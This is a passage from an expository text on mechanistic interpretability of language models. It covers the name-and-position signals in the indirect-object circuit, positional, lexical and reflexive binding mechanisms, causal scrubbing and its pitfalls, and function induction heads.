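- Replacing the names throughout with unrelated ones gives, for example, "Alice and Bob … Bob". The position is the same, but the name has nothing to do with the receiving prompt.

Combining the changes gives six kinds of source prompt, including "John and Mary … Mary", where the repeated name differs but its position is the same. For each kind, Wang and colleagues inserted the four heads' outputs from the source prompt into the model's run on the original prompt and measured Mary's logit minus John's. They used ordinary patching rather than path patching because the name movers and the heads related to them also affect one another.

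If the heads passed on only the name or only the position, changing the other would make no difference to the result.

| Source prompt | Position | Repeated name | Measured logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | original | unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
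| John and Mary … John | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Both candidates fail because both features matter. Position matters more. Inverting it alone takes the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so John now has a higher logit than Mary. Inverting the name alone roughly halves the original difference. The one-word switch in the last row gives −3.16, which would have looked like good support for either candidate.

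The last column comes from a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if original and −1 if inverted. Name is 1 if original, 0 if unrelated and −1 if inverted. The formula ranks the six results correctly, but every measured value is higher than the formula's, by 0.14 to 0.45. Adding a constant of about 0.28 cuts the average error from 0.28 to 0.10. Summing the two effects also works because they are nearly independent. Inverting the name lowers the logit difference by 1.78 when the position is original and by 2.17 when it is inverted.

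*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) supports the same answer with a different method. It splits the heads' outputs into parts for the repeated name, its position and the name that appears once. The S-inhibition heads affect the queries of name mover 10.0 through the parts for the repeated name and its position, and hardly at all through the part for the name that appears once.

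### What "position" means

"Position" is still a loose description. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" changes four properties of the first "John", any of which could be the signal: its place in the text, its distance from the second "John", its order among the names, and which side of "and" it is on.

To test whether absolute position matters, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two Johns. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it, so absolute position does not seem to matter. They expected the position signal to be mostly the distance between the two Johns, but admitted that they did not fully know what either the position signal or the name signal is.

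Wang and colleagues traced the position signal to the duplicate token and induction heads. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second John rather than the first, so some earlier head must bring the signal there. When the researchers patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from prompts with an altered position, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Prompts that repeated a different name in the same position produced less than 8 percent of that drop. The earlier heads therefore supply the position but very little of the name, which the S-inhibition heads may read from the second John.

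Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, then examined the earlier heads' outputs. In the attention output of layer 5, they found three features that affected the logit difference and whose response to a repeated name depended on whether the name first appeared before or after "and". This suggested that the signal is which side of "and" the name first appeared on, and they tested this by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second John.

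One set of source prompts had different names, an extra sentence at the start and extra words between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". Patching from these prompts preserved 93 percent of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero preserves none. This counts against the explanation Wang and colleagues had favoured, that the signal is the distance between the two mentions. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and patching from it preserved 43 percent. If the signal were the name's rank in the sentence, this change should not have lowered the percentage.

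The signal depends on the word "and", so it is closer to a surface token pattern than "position" suggests. Kissane and colleagues proposed that the signal encodes only which side of "and" a name is on. That seems too strong, since 43 percent of the logit difference remained without the word. "Alongside" is also a less common way to join two names, and may have changed how the model processes the rest of the sentence.

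### The account as a causal model

Mueller and colleagues turned the name-and-position account into a causal model for their benchmark. Its two intermediate variables are the repeated name and its position. After a swap, the causal model compares each variable with the receiving prompt, codes it as 1 if it matches and −1 if it does not, and computes:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name

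They fitted these weights to their own prompts and got values similar to the original ones, except that the constant was much smaller than 0.28. The causal model predicts a logit difference of 2.82 with no swap, 1.29 if only the name changes, −1.19 if only the position changes, and −2.73 if both do.

Building the source prompts takes care even with a well-known task. In their appendix, Mueller and colleagues say that the one-word switch inverts only the name, and that combining both changes inverts the name and the position. Their example prompts show that the one-word switch inverts both, and the combination inverts only the name. The wrong labels would have produced very different weights, so the mistake seems to be only in the text.

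The original experiment always moved the complete outputs of all four heads. The benchmark sets the harder test of moving one variable and leaving the other alone, even when the source prompt differs in both. Mueller and colleagues tried this with whole heads and with parts of the heads' outputs. Distributed alignment search, which finds rotated axes in a network's activations, uses the causal model's predictions to learn which directions to swap. The masking methods learn which existing dimensions or principal components (the directions along which the outputs vary most) to swap. The scores are mean squared errors in the logit difference, so lower is better.

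| What the method swaps | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| A selection of dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| A selection of principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the two variables can be separated, but the evidence is much better for position than for the name. The position differs in two of the three kinds of source prompt, and there the causal model predicts a drop of 4.01. A patch with no effect would miss that drop every time, giving an error of about 10.7 (two thirds of 4.01 squared) plus the ordinary variation between prompts. All four methods do far better than that. For the name, the predicted drop is only 1.54, so a patch with no effect would have an error of about 1.6 plus the same variation, and an error of 2.08 may not be much of an improvement.

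The results for whole heads also show the risk of testing heads one at a time. Moving head 7.3 alone gave an error of 12.03 for position, about as bad as moving nothing. But adding 7.3 to a swap of 7.9 and 8.6 reduced the error from 3.15 to 2.45, the best result for any combination of whole heads.

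## Separating three candidates with one prompt pair: how models retrieve paired words

Wang and colleagues needed six kinds of source prompt to measure how much the S-inhibition heads rely on a name and how much on its position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used a single kind of prompt pair to separate three candidate descriptions of how language models answer questions such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" To answer, a model must track which name goes with which food (researchers call this binding) and then retrieve the right name.

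### The case for position

The accepted view was that models retrieve the name by its position in the list. On that view, the model identifies "pie" as part of the second pair, then looks up the name in that pair.

Several experiments supported something like this. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B short texts about two people and the countries they live in. They proposed that the model adds the same label, a "binding ID", to its activations for both members of a pair. They estimated the difference between the two pairs' labels by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the labels on the two countries. The model then matched each person with the wrong country, and its accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the labels on the people as well brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent. They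 also altered the model's information about token positions so that the two people appeared to trade places, and this barely changed the answers. So if the label encodes a position, that position is more like "second pair" than "ninth token".

The evidence from longer lists was less consistent. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used lists of seven objects in seven boxes and found a direction in the activations of Llama2-7B along which the boxes line up in order of mention. Shifting the first box's activation along this direction moved the model's answer down the list. In one example, the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Shifts of one to six steps gave stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, so the third step gave the map again instead of the coat.

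Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, connected position to particular attention heads. They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B for the same kind of seven-box list. To test whether heads carry position, they patched them from source prompts with entirely different objects and box labels. If the source prompt asks about the third box and the heads pass on its position, the model should name the third object in the receiving prompt. Two groups of heads seemed to do this, and 5 of 7 heads in one group and 14 of 20 in the other carried the position.

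The clearest result comes from *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one example, the answer to the receiving prompt is coffee, the second drink. The source prompt reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so its answer is tea, the first drink. Patching the last token's residual stream from the source prompt into the receiving prompt at any layer between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the receiving prompt. Neither prompt has beer as its answer, so the patch could not have carried a finished answer. It must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up. Beyond layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because by then the model had already looked up the drink.

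Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the strongest results came from lists of two or three groups, and that position explained the model's behaviour less well in lists of seven. They wanted to know what happens with 20 groups.

### Three candidates and one prompt pair

They wrote three causal models, each with one intermediate variable. The target is the word the question asks for.

- The positional model stores the number of the group that the question is about, and outputs the target from the group with that number.
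- The lexical model stores the word in the question, and outputs the target from the group that contains that word.
- The reflexive model stores a pointer to the target itself, and outputs the target if it can find it in the prompt.

The lexical model is the obvious way to do the task, but it can't find an answer that comes before its paired word, because attention only looks backwards. Suppose the text is "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" The transformer processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so the activations at "Tim" can't contain the information that Tim goes with tea, and a search for a name marked with "tea" would find nothing. The reflexive model, in which the transformer looks up an answer it already has a pointer to, seems odd but would work here, because the activations at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim". When the question mentions tea again, the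 transformer can copy this pointer to the last token and use it to find the name.

All three causal models give the right answer on every ordinary prompt, so they differ only after a swap. Most swaps don't separate them either. Take the receiving prompt below and use the same list as the source, but with a question about Ann. The positional model brings in "group 1", the lexical model brings in "Ann", and the reflexive model brings in a pointer to "ale". All of them lead to "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore rearranged the pairs in the source prompt. Both prompts spell out each pair in the style of "Tim loves tea" and end with a question:

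- Receiving prompt: Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea, with the question "What does Tim love?" (answer: tea)
- Source prompt: Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea, with the question "What does Ann love?" (answer: pie)

In the source prompt, Ann is in the second group and is paired with pie. In the receiving prompt, Joe is in the second group, Ann is paired with ale, and Pete is paired with pie.

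| Candidate | Value from the source | What it finds in the receiving prompt | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | group 2 | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Patch has no effect | – | Tim loves tea | tea |

Each food in the list now corresponds to a different outcome, including the one where the patch does nothing. With 20 groups, the three predictions can fall anywhere in the list, and there are at least 16 other answers that no candidate predicts.

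The researchers still had to choose which activation to move, so they patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, this vector carries the information needed for retrieval in layers 16 to 18, and after that it holds the retrieved word. For each model, they used the last layer before retrieval.

### Where each mechanism shows up

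The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on two tasks. One task was about objects in boxes and the other about musicians at a festival ("John performed rock music on the piano"). Two of the models, gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, were tested on all ten tasks.

In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in gemma-2-2b-it. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions, but they became rarer with distance from the group that the positional model predicted. For example, a patch that pointed to group 10 might produce the word from group 9 or group 12. The position signal is therefore still present in the middle of the list but imprecise, which a score that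 counted only exact matches would have missed.

The spread gets worse as the list gets longer. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to the length of the lists of 20. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups matters more than the amount of text. The spread may also depend on how the prompt is set up. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar spread in Gemma models when the text describes removing an object from a box, but little or none when the prompt begins with two worked examples.

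The other two mechanisms made up for the blur to different degrees, depending on where the target sits within its group. In the festival task, each group contains a person, a genre and an instrument, in that order. The model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the question asks for the person, on the lexical one when it asks for the instrument, and on both when it asks for the genre. We would expect this because attention runs only backward, so only the last word in a group can attend to both of the others.

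The researchers tested this explanation by blocking attention in gemma-2-2b-it on the box task, where the model normally gets 98 percent of questions right. When the target came first in its group, they stopped the repeated word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12. Accuracy fell to 6 percent, as expected if the question has to pick up a pointer there. When the target came last, they stopped the question's word from attending to any of the listed objects or boxes in every layer, and accuracy was still 90 percent. This fits the lexical mechanism, which needs only the word already in the question.

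### A pointer to the answer or the answer itself

If the transformer outputs "pie", this prompt pair can't show whether the patch carried a pointer or the finished answer. The reflexive model predicts "pie", but that is also the correct answer to the source prompt, so copying the answer would produce the same output.

To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a second set of prompts in which the answer to the source prompt does not appear in the receiving prompt. In their example, the list in the receiving prompt stays the same, but the question is now about Ann. The source prompt changes by one word, so that Ann loves cod instead of pie.

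If the patch carries the finished answer, the model should output "cod". If it carries a pointer to "cod", the pointer has no target, and the answer has to come from somewhere else. Both questions are about Ann this time, so the lexical model and an ineffective patch both predict "ale". That overlap doesn't matter here because we are only checking whether "cod" appears.

The patch did not make the model output "cod". The model might still have received "cod" as a finished answer and then suppressed it because the word was not in the prompt. To test this, the researchers repeated the patch one layer later, when the model has already retrieved the answer, and the model did output "cod". The later layers therefore don't stop the model from outputting a food that is missing from the prompt, so the earlier patch must have lacked the finished answer.

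This check can't rule out suppression within the one layer between the two patches, but another experiment makes it unlikely. The researchers returned to the original prompts, where the source's answer appears in the receiving prompt, and blocked the last token from attending to that answer. The model could no longer produce the word after the earlier patch, but it could after the later one. Suppression of words absent from the prompt would not explain this, because the word was still in the prompt.

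They also tried source prompts whose question was about someone missing from the receiving prompt, such as "Max". When the lexical and reflexive signals had nothing to refer to, the model relied on position, which was, as usual, less precise for groups in the middle. This may partly explain why earlier work found position so dominant. In the 2024 experiment on Llama-7B, the source prompts for the position test shared no objects or labels with the receiving prompts, so position was the only signal that could have produced an answer from the list. The experiment showed that the heads carry position, but it didn't test position against the other two mechanisms. This objection is weaker for the stories about drinks, where both prompts ask about the same character. A lexical signal would have kept the answer at "coffee", but the model said "beer". Position seems to have been enough to determine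 the answer when there were only two groups.

### One causal model for all three

None of the three causal models describes the whole list, so the researchers combined them. For each group i, the combined model calculates a score for the target word in that group:

score_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] · 1[i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive models point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so neighbouring groups also get part of the positional score. The other two mechanisms each add a weight to a single group, where the bracket equals 1. In the four-pair example, i_P = 2, i_L = 1 and i_R = 3. "Jam" gets the peak of the curve, "ale" and "pie" each get one of the added weights plus a smaller value from the curve, and "tea" gets only the curve's value at group 4. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

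The width of the curve depends on where in the list of n groups it is centred:

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Each group can have its own lexical and reflexive weights, so a list of 20 groups has 44 parameters to fit: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, w_pos, α, β and γ.

To fit them, the researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the network's probabilities over those swaps. They used 70 percent of the combinations for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. They scored the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcomes in common.

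These are the scores for gemma-2-2b-it on the festival task, by what the question asks for.

| Causal model | Person | Genre | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
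| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined model averages 0.95. The model based on exact position alone, which the researchers use to represent the accepted view, averages 0.44, worse than a uniform guess at 0.50.

That comparison somewhat understates how much position explains. The score heavily penalises a prediction that puts all its probability on one group. If the network gives that group 20 percent, the prediction scores only 0.39, even if no other group is more likely. Blurred position alone averages 0.76, well above a uniform guess, and removing position from the combined model lowers the average to 0.67. Position is therefore still a large part of the explanation, although the accepted view was wrong about how sharp the position signal is and whether it works alone.

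The other rows confirm the pattern from the swaps. For questions about the person, removing the lexical mechanism lowers the score by only 0.01, while removing the reflexive one lowers it to 0.69, no better than blurred position alone. For questions about the instrument, removing the lexical mechanism lowers the score much more than removing the reflexive one.

The combined model did about as well for qwen2.5-7b-it and on a task about sports, with scores between 0.92 and 0.95, but the balance between the mechanisms was different. In the Qwen model, removing the reflexive mechanism for questions about the person lowered the score only to 0.86, because position has more influence there.

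The formula adds the lexical and reflexive signals, so it leaves out some interactions the researchers observed. For instance, the reflexive signal weakens the lexical one when the two point to groups close together. The formula's high scores suggest that such interactions don't matter much on average, though they could matter for particular combinations.

### What long filler text changes

Real documents rarely list their facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. They tested gemma-2-2b-it this way on the box task, with up to 500 tokens of filler in each gap.

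Adding filler changed little at first, even when it made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence. Position gained a little influence, and answers near the predicted group became slightly more common, but the position signal became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler in total, this signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the very first group, and remained stronger in the second half.

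The researchers suggest this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, the tendency of language models to overlook information in the middle of a long text. This is a reasonable guess, but they tested one small model, and their filler contained nothing else to keep track of, whereas ordinary text would give the model many more things to bind.

### From the last token to particular heads

The main experiment patched the entire residual stream at the last token, so its results describe a computation and where its inputs are at a certain layer, but not which heads perform any part of it. Each of the three signals could come from a different set of heads, or the same heads could handle several of them.

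Copying attention weights instead of the residual stream tests the heads more directly, but it can't always distinguish these candidates. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts in which two boxes exchange their contents. They copied the attention weights of a group of heads in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from a source prompt where the answer was in a different place. In the receiving prompt, the logit of the object in that place rose by 6.79. In a control where only the objects differed, the logit of the source's object rose by just 0.26. These heads clearly help determine which place the model takes its answer from. But attention weights are tied to token positions, so copying them moves attention to the same place whether the head found that place by its order or by the name of the box. The small rise in the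 control is also unsurprising, since attention weights don't carry the objects' identities.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied how heads choose where to attend. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of nine objects in nine boxes and picked out nine heads that often attend to the right box. For each head, they compared how its queries interact with the keys of matching and non-matching boxes. This gave them one set of directions for box order, usually spanning two or three dimensions, and another for object identity, usually spanning nine or ten.

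They then took the keys of the right box and a wrong one and swapped only the parts that lie along these directions. Swapping either the order or the identity moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had almost no effect. A single head can therefore use both the positional and the lexical signal, and calling it a "position head" would describe only part of what it does. Lee and colleagues did not look for the reflexive signal, and they asked for the last word in each group, where that signal matters least.

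## Testing a precise rule

The combined causal model for paired words gave a probability for every answer in the list. A rule this exact allows two tests that a looser description doesn't. If the rule covers everything a circuit uses, researchers should be able to replace everything else with values from other inputs without hurting the transformer's performance. The rule also gives an output for any combination of inputs, so it predicts exactly which new answer a patch will produce.

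### Replacing everything the rule leaves out

The first test comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood wanted a standard way to check explanations of neural networks, so that researchers would not have to design new ablations for every study. Like an interchange intervention, causal scrubbing starts from a candidate causal model, but it makes as many of the replacements allowed by the rule as possible at once. If the rule is correct, performance should stay the same.

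Ordinary ablations are less suited to testing what information a component processes, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the team's longer write-up. Causal scrubbing can test this because the allowed replacements depend on what each component is supposed to compute. The algorithm works like this:

1. Pick a random input, the reference input, and note its right answer.
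2. Start at the output. For each component that feeds into it and has a role in the rule, pick a random input that gives the matching variable the same value as the reference input does.
3. For the components that feed into it but have no role, take the activations from one random input.
4. Go back to each component that has a role and repeat steps 2 and 3 there, with the input picked for that component as the new reference. Continue back to the model's own inputs.
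5. Compute forwards from all these pieces, and compare the output with the right answer from step 1.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer.

Suppose each input is three numbers, and a network answers "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. In the candidate rule, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results. Component C has no role. The reference input is (5, 6, 7), so the right answer is "true".

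For D, the algorithm can pick any input whose answer is "true", such as (1, 9, 2), where the first number fails the check and the second passes. A then needs an input whose first number is 3 or less, such as (2, 0, 8), and B needs one whose second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 4, 5). C can have any input. If the rule is right, the network still outputs "true", even though none of the pieces came from (5, 6, 7).

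The usual score is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_intact)

L_intact is the loss of the untouched model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_baseline is the loss when nothing connects the relevant components to the right answer. A perfect rule scores 100 percent, but the score is not a true fraction because it can be negative or exceed 100 percent.

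### The induction rule in a small transformer

The team applied the method to induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads. The team used web text ending in tokens after which repetition often helps predict the next word. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two heads' outputs were replaced with their outputs on unrelated text. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 difference.

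Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model reads as "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs". The textbook rule makes three claims about an induction head at the second "urs":

- Its query depends only on the token "urs".
- The key at "ley" depends only on a previous-token head in the first layer, which copies "urs" one position forward.
- The value at "ley" depends only on the token "ley".

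To test the claim about queries, the researchers kept the real tokens but replaced the first-layer heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text. This recovered 51 percent of the loss. The same test for values recovered 90 percent. For keys, they kept only what the previous-token head copies from the position before and took that head's attention weights from unrelated text, which recovered 79 percent. All three replacements together recovered only 35 percent, so the loss was still about 0.194.

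The textbook rule was therefore missing a lot. Other first-layer heads also give some of their attention to the current or previous token, and the induction heads might use their output. When the researchers allowed for this, still taking attention weights from unrelated text, the joint score rose to 62 percent.

They next let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. In the example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, and a head might attend more strongly after two matches than after one. This change raised the score to 76 percent.

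Part of the remaining gap came from three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, for instance, one of these heads also attended to every earlier "Democratic". Attention weights from another text don't reproduce this pattern. When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head intact, the score reached 91 percent.

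A rule that leaves heads intact doesn't specify what they do. Leaving the whole model intact would score 100 percent and explain nothing. The researchers found a more specific rule by noticing that a first-layer head gives the same output whether it attends to the current token or to another copy of it. They split the output of each of the three heads into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, and a remainder. For the queries, they took the remainder from unrelated text. They also went back to scrambling the previous-token head's attention. The score fell to 86 percent, but they preferred this rule because it held up under more replacements and explained more of the first layer.

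| Rule | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads contribute | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads reduced to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Part of the remaining shortfall arose because the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". In an appendix, the researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical groups and swapped attention weights only within each group. That brought the joint score to 89 percent.

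In every row of the table, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook rule, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Small errors in separate parts of a rule therefore compound quickly, and three claims that each recover 90 percent would together recover only about 73 percent.

Even the final rule is incomplete, because it specifies which tokens the heads use but not how the heads compare them. Its reliance on three tokens fits the evidence from Mistral-7B that heads attend more strongly after longer matches.

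### A network that checks brackets

The team also tested their earlier account, worked out by other methods, of how a small network classifies strings of round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The network has three layers of two heads each, takes strings of up to 40 brackets, and is right on 99.99 percent of random strings. Under the proposed rule, a string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and if the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from right to left. The account assigned the first check to heads 1.0 and 2.0 and the second to head 2.1.

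This recovered 88 percent of the loss, but the first check was misdescribed. The string ")(" has one bracket of each kind, yet heads 1.0 and 2.0 tend to treat strings like it as unbalanced. They seem to check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket. Adding the opening-bracket condition raised the score to 93 percent. Nobody could have inferred that condition from the network's answers, because the second check would catch strings like ")(" anyway.

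The account of head 2.1 failed when the researchers made it more specific. They proposed that an earlier head computes, at each position, what share of the brackets from there to the end of the string are opening brackets. To test this, they replaced head 2.1's input at every position with the input from a different string that had the same share at that position, and the score fell to 77 percent. The earlier head also gives some attention to brackets before the position, and adjusting the share for this raised the score to 84 percent. When they tested all the detailed claims together, the score was 72 percent.

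The 72 percent figure makes the result look better than it is. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, while guessing "balanced" with a probability of 26 percent for every string, which is the true share, would give 0.57. The percentage is high because the baseline is so bad. Shuffling the right answers makes a very confident network confidently wrong, with a loss of 4.30. The researchers acknowledged this, but replied that the scrubbed network is still very confident too, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. Its accuracy supports their reply, since it got 82 percent of strings right, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced".

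### What a good score can miss

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on small programs whose workings they knew, and it often did well. For a program that added four digits in a fixed order, candidate explanations that got more of the order wrong had a higher loss.

Causal scrubbing can't tell apart two rules that allow the same replacements. For example, one program outputs "true" if 1/x is smaller than 1/y. For positive numbers, this gives the same answers as checking whether x is greater than y, so a rule with the simpler check scores perfectly even though the program never compares x and y directly. A Redwood researcher replied that the problem shrinks when a rule has more steps. Quicksort and mergesort both sort a list, but a rule that spells out quicksort's intermediate steps would fail on a network that uses mergesort.

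A milder version of the same problem occurs when two properties usually agree in the data. Most strings with equal numbers of brackets either start with an opening bracket or fail the second check anyway, which helps explain why the wrong first check still scored 88 percent. The researchers said this score alone would not have shown them that anything needed fixing.

Errors can also cancel out. Scheurer and colleagues give the example of a program that should compute exclusive-or on two bits, but returns the first bit instead. It is wrong on two of the four possible inputs, so its average error is 0.5. To test the false rule that only the second bit matters, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first. The output is now random, which makes it worse on the inputs the program got right and better on those it got wrong. The average error is still 0.5, so the false rule gets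 a score of 100 percent.

Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking each input separately, which would reveal this, and Redwood's researchers told them that they had started to do so. A Redwood researcher also suggested judging a rule by the worst set of replacements it allows. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would avoid the problem in their main examples, though they thought it might show less about how wrong a rule is. Averaging is also useful because a network's output contains some random noise, and comparing outputs one by one would penalise a rule for failing to reproduce it.

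Something similar could happen in a real circuit. Redwood Research gives the example of heads that suppress a behaviour, such as the negative name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. A rule that leaves these heads out may overstate how much the remaining heads contribute, and so recover all the performance even though it also leaves out some heads that help.

Finally, the method can put the model in a state it would never normally reach. Redwood prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because every replacement is an activation the model produced, but the combination of replacements may still be very unusual. The most detailed test of the bracket network combined pieces of up to 51 different strings. Head 2.1 received input from a different string at each position, and one false alarm among them could make it signal "unbalanced". A rule that is only slightly wrong can therefore get a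 low score.

When the researchers also randomised one part of head 2.1's input, the score rose from 77 to 81 percent. They didn't take this as evidence for the new rule, because mixing strings also breaks up correlations that can make the network's errors worse.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote of these scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He thought the results showed that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had described, and said they were part of why the team left interpretability research. He would now judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. One commenter replied that explanations of some very small networks had done better, including one for modular arithmetic. The doubts about the percentages seem fair, but the researchers did use the method to find specific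 errors in both rules, which they could then correct.

### Predicting the new answer

A reader of the original post asked whether researchers could also make replacements that should change the model's behaviour, and check that they do. The team liked the idea but warned that such a test might push the model so far from its normal inputs that even a correct rule would fail. A successful test can still be very informative, because a patch that merely disrupts the model is unlikely to produce the one answer the rule predicts.

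*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied prompts with consistently wrong sums, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Language models learn from the examples to answer 7. In their accuracy tests, Ye and colleagues kept the expected answer out of the examples' answers, so a model could not succeed by copying it.

Using path patching on Gemma-2 9B, they found a circuit that resembles an induction circuit. They propose that the model computes the ordinary sum, 2, before it processes the 3, and that previous-token heads record the mismatch at the 3. A second group of heads, which they call function induction heads, would then carry the mismatch to the final equals sign. These heads would retrieve "+1", whereas an ordinary induction head would retrieve the token itself.

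To check that the second group matters, they took the outputs of six of its heads from a prompt with ordinary sums and inserted them into the run with wrong sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86 percent to 0, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. This test showed that the heads were necessary with 16 examples in the prompt, which is reassuring because they had searched for the circuit on prompts with only four, where the model was right just 33 percent of the time.

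This still doesn't show that the heads carry "+1", because removing any essential part of the off-by-one step could bring back ordinary addition. Ye and colleagues therefore added the heads' outputs to prompts with no addition in them, such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally complete with 3. If the heads carry "+1", their outputs should raise the score for 4 in this prompt and for 8 in "6=6, 7=". If they carry a copied digit, their outputs should raise that digit's score whatever the prompt.

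The results fit "+1" only for the heads as a group. Head 39.7 raises the score of the next digit, 32.1 raises the scores of all larger digits, 24.9 lowers the score of the digit in the prompt, and 28.6 lowers the score of the one before it. When the outputs of nine heads were added together, the score changes matched "+1" across the ten digits. Ye and colleagues measured these changes rather than how often the model's answer switched, so this test has no success rate to compare with the fall from 86 percent to 0.

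The same heads' effects also varied with the offset when the sums in the examples were off by −2, −1 or 2. Head 25.13 seems to specialise in shifts of two.

The heads also help with base-8 addition, where their limits are easier to see. In base 8, 13 + 35 is 50, while the ordinary sum is 48, so the model has to change both digits. On 100 sums like this, it changed both digits in only 16. On 100 sums whose answer is the same in both bases, it wrongly changed a digit in 7. Without the six heads, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model can learn a simple shift from the examples but struggles to learn when to apply it.

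### Adding a difference to a run of 100s

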